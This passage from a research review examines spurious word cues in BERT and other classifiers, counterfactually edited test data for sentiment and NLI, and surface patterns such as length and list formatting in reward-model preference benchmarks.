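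Two of the paper's other results suggest that the model uses the meaning of these words. All eight IMDB patterns had passed the earlier screening, so BERT misclassified negative reviews as positive more often when they contained words like "superb", or made the reverse mistake with negative words. Such reviews may be more mixed, but the result is hard to reconcile with a model that doesn't use the words. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with the eight patterns from BERT's internal vectors, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Erasing directions is imprecise, however, and on MNLI it also lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points.

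The code for some IMDB patterns compares whole strings between spaces, so it does not match "superb" when the word begins with a capital letter or is followed by a comma. An edited review could therefore pass the check and still contain the word.

Some null results may therefore mean only that BERT does not depend on those strings. The test is most informative about words that Joshi and colleagues call irrelevant, such as "Spielberg", because an edit can remove the whole cue without changing the correct label. This is harder with a sentiment word, since removing the whole cue can change the correct label too.

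In the toxicity results, the largest shift in BERT, −66.8 points, was for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are as closely tied to toxicity as praise is to a positive review, so by the reasoning applied to sentiment they should have been rejected too. GPT-4o may have removed some of the actual toxicity along with the insults. The human reviewer found the label unchanged in 49 of 50 edited comments, but the 50 included only five from each pattern. UNMASK also removed other patterns in the same edits, so the insults may not have caused the whole shift.

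The null result does not directly apply to the spurious words that others had reported for SST-2. None of UNMASK's ten patterns contains "Spielberg", or "recycled", "seal" or "sitcom", which annotators had confirmed as spurious for Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had checked their candidates by swapping in synonyms, and Chew and colleagues had not removed their words from real texts. It is still unknown whether BERT relies on any of these words in SST-2. Testing this would not require UNMASK's first stages, because the candidates already exist and most of the edits would be simple.

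### Changing the label and keeping the word

Edits can also leave a suspected cue in place while changing the correct label, as in Srikanth and Rudinger's test of RoBERTa. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to edit IMDB reviews and SNLI pairs this way. For reviews, they told workers to reverse the sentiment without making unnecessary changes.

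A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was 80.0% accurate on original test reviews but only 51.0% accurate on edited ones. BERT's accuracies were 87.4% and 82.2%. The linear classifier gave large weights to words like "romantic" and "horror", which the editors had little reason to change. In the original and edited training reviews combined, these words occurred about equally often with each label. After training on both sets, the linear classifier's accuracy on edited reviews rose to 87.3%.

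BERT's small drop suggests that it relied mainly on wording the editors had changed, which fits the idea that it used the sentiment in UNMASK's reviews. In NLI, where the comparison is more demanding, BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on original pairs and 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise. Neither figure shows which word was responsible, since any unedited word could be a cue.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, aimed such edits at particular two-word sequences in SNLI. The method ranks them with a variant of local mutual information that uses the logarithm of the count:

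score(w, label) = log count(w, label) · log [ p(label | w) / p(label) ]

The logarithm gives common sequences less of an advantage. The original measure ranked "in the" first for contradiction, although only 42% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions. The new measure ranks "nobody is" first, and its share of contradictions rounds to 100%. A sequence that occurs only once with a label scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

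GPT-5-mini then edited each premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis with the suspicious sequence unchanged. The resulting test set contained 468 original premise-hypothesis pairs and an edited version of each. ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, classified 81.6% of the set correctly but got both versions right for only 63.5% of the original pairs. That is about 172 errors across 171 original pairs and their edits, so the model almost never got both versions wrong. A model that gives both versions the same label despite the edited premise would produce this pattern.

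The result still doesn't prove that the two-word sequences caused the errors, because the model might have missed the edits just as often in pairs without one. Román Jaimes reports no comparison with those pairs.

Further training on similar edits raised the share of examples for which the model labeled both versions correctly to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI data fell by one point, to 88.4%, when each round of training also included a fresh sample of original pairs, and to 84.1% when it didn't. GPT-5-mini wrote the edits for both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning its style.

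Training on edits may also teach a model only about the kinds of edit it has seen. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) examined this by training models on one type of edit, such as changes to negation, and testing them on others, such as changes to quantifiers. It found that the benefit depends on the type of edit, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite as a reason for using their own edits only for testing.

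### Patterns in preference data

The first stages of UNMASK need no trained model, so Ravuru and Srivastava also ran them on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The table shows some of the patterns that predicted which answer was preferred.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio |
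|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Request about personal information, answer with a refusal phrase | Preferred | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.83 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |

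In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

Some of these patterns may be legitimate. Refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often the right answer, so a refusal phrase there is more like "excellent" in a film review than like "Spielberg". The names of the school houses in Harry Potter predicted preferred answers with an odds ratio of 3.6. Ravuru and Srivastava call this annotation noise, but a house name could be the correct answer to a question.

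They present the patterns as known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model, and the models' preferences may differ from the benchmark's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested models directly, using double rewriting to create pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and the version formatted as a list in 89.5%. In the Focus part of RewardBench2, by contrast, long answers and bullet points predicted rejection.

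The reward models may prefer lists partly because of their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. But a preference that models share with people is not necessarily an error, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of the list comparisons. They disagreed in more than half of the comparisons for vague answers and unnecessary jargon.

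Further training on pairs with the exaggerated answer marked as worse reduced the average disagreement across five features from 39.4% to 32.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues based the human comparison on 100 pairs per feature, so the figures for individual features are rough.
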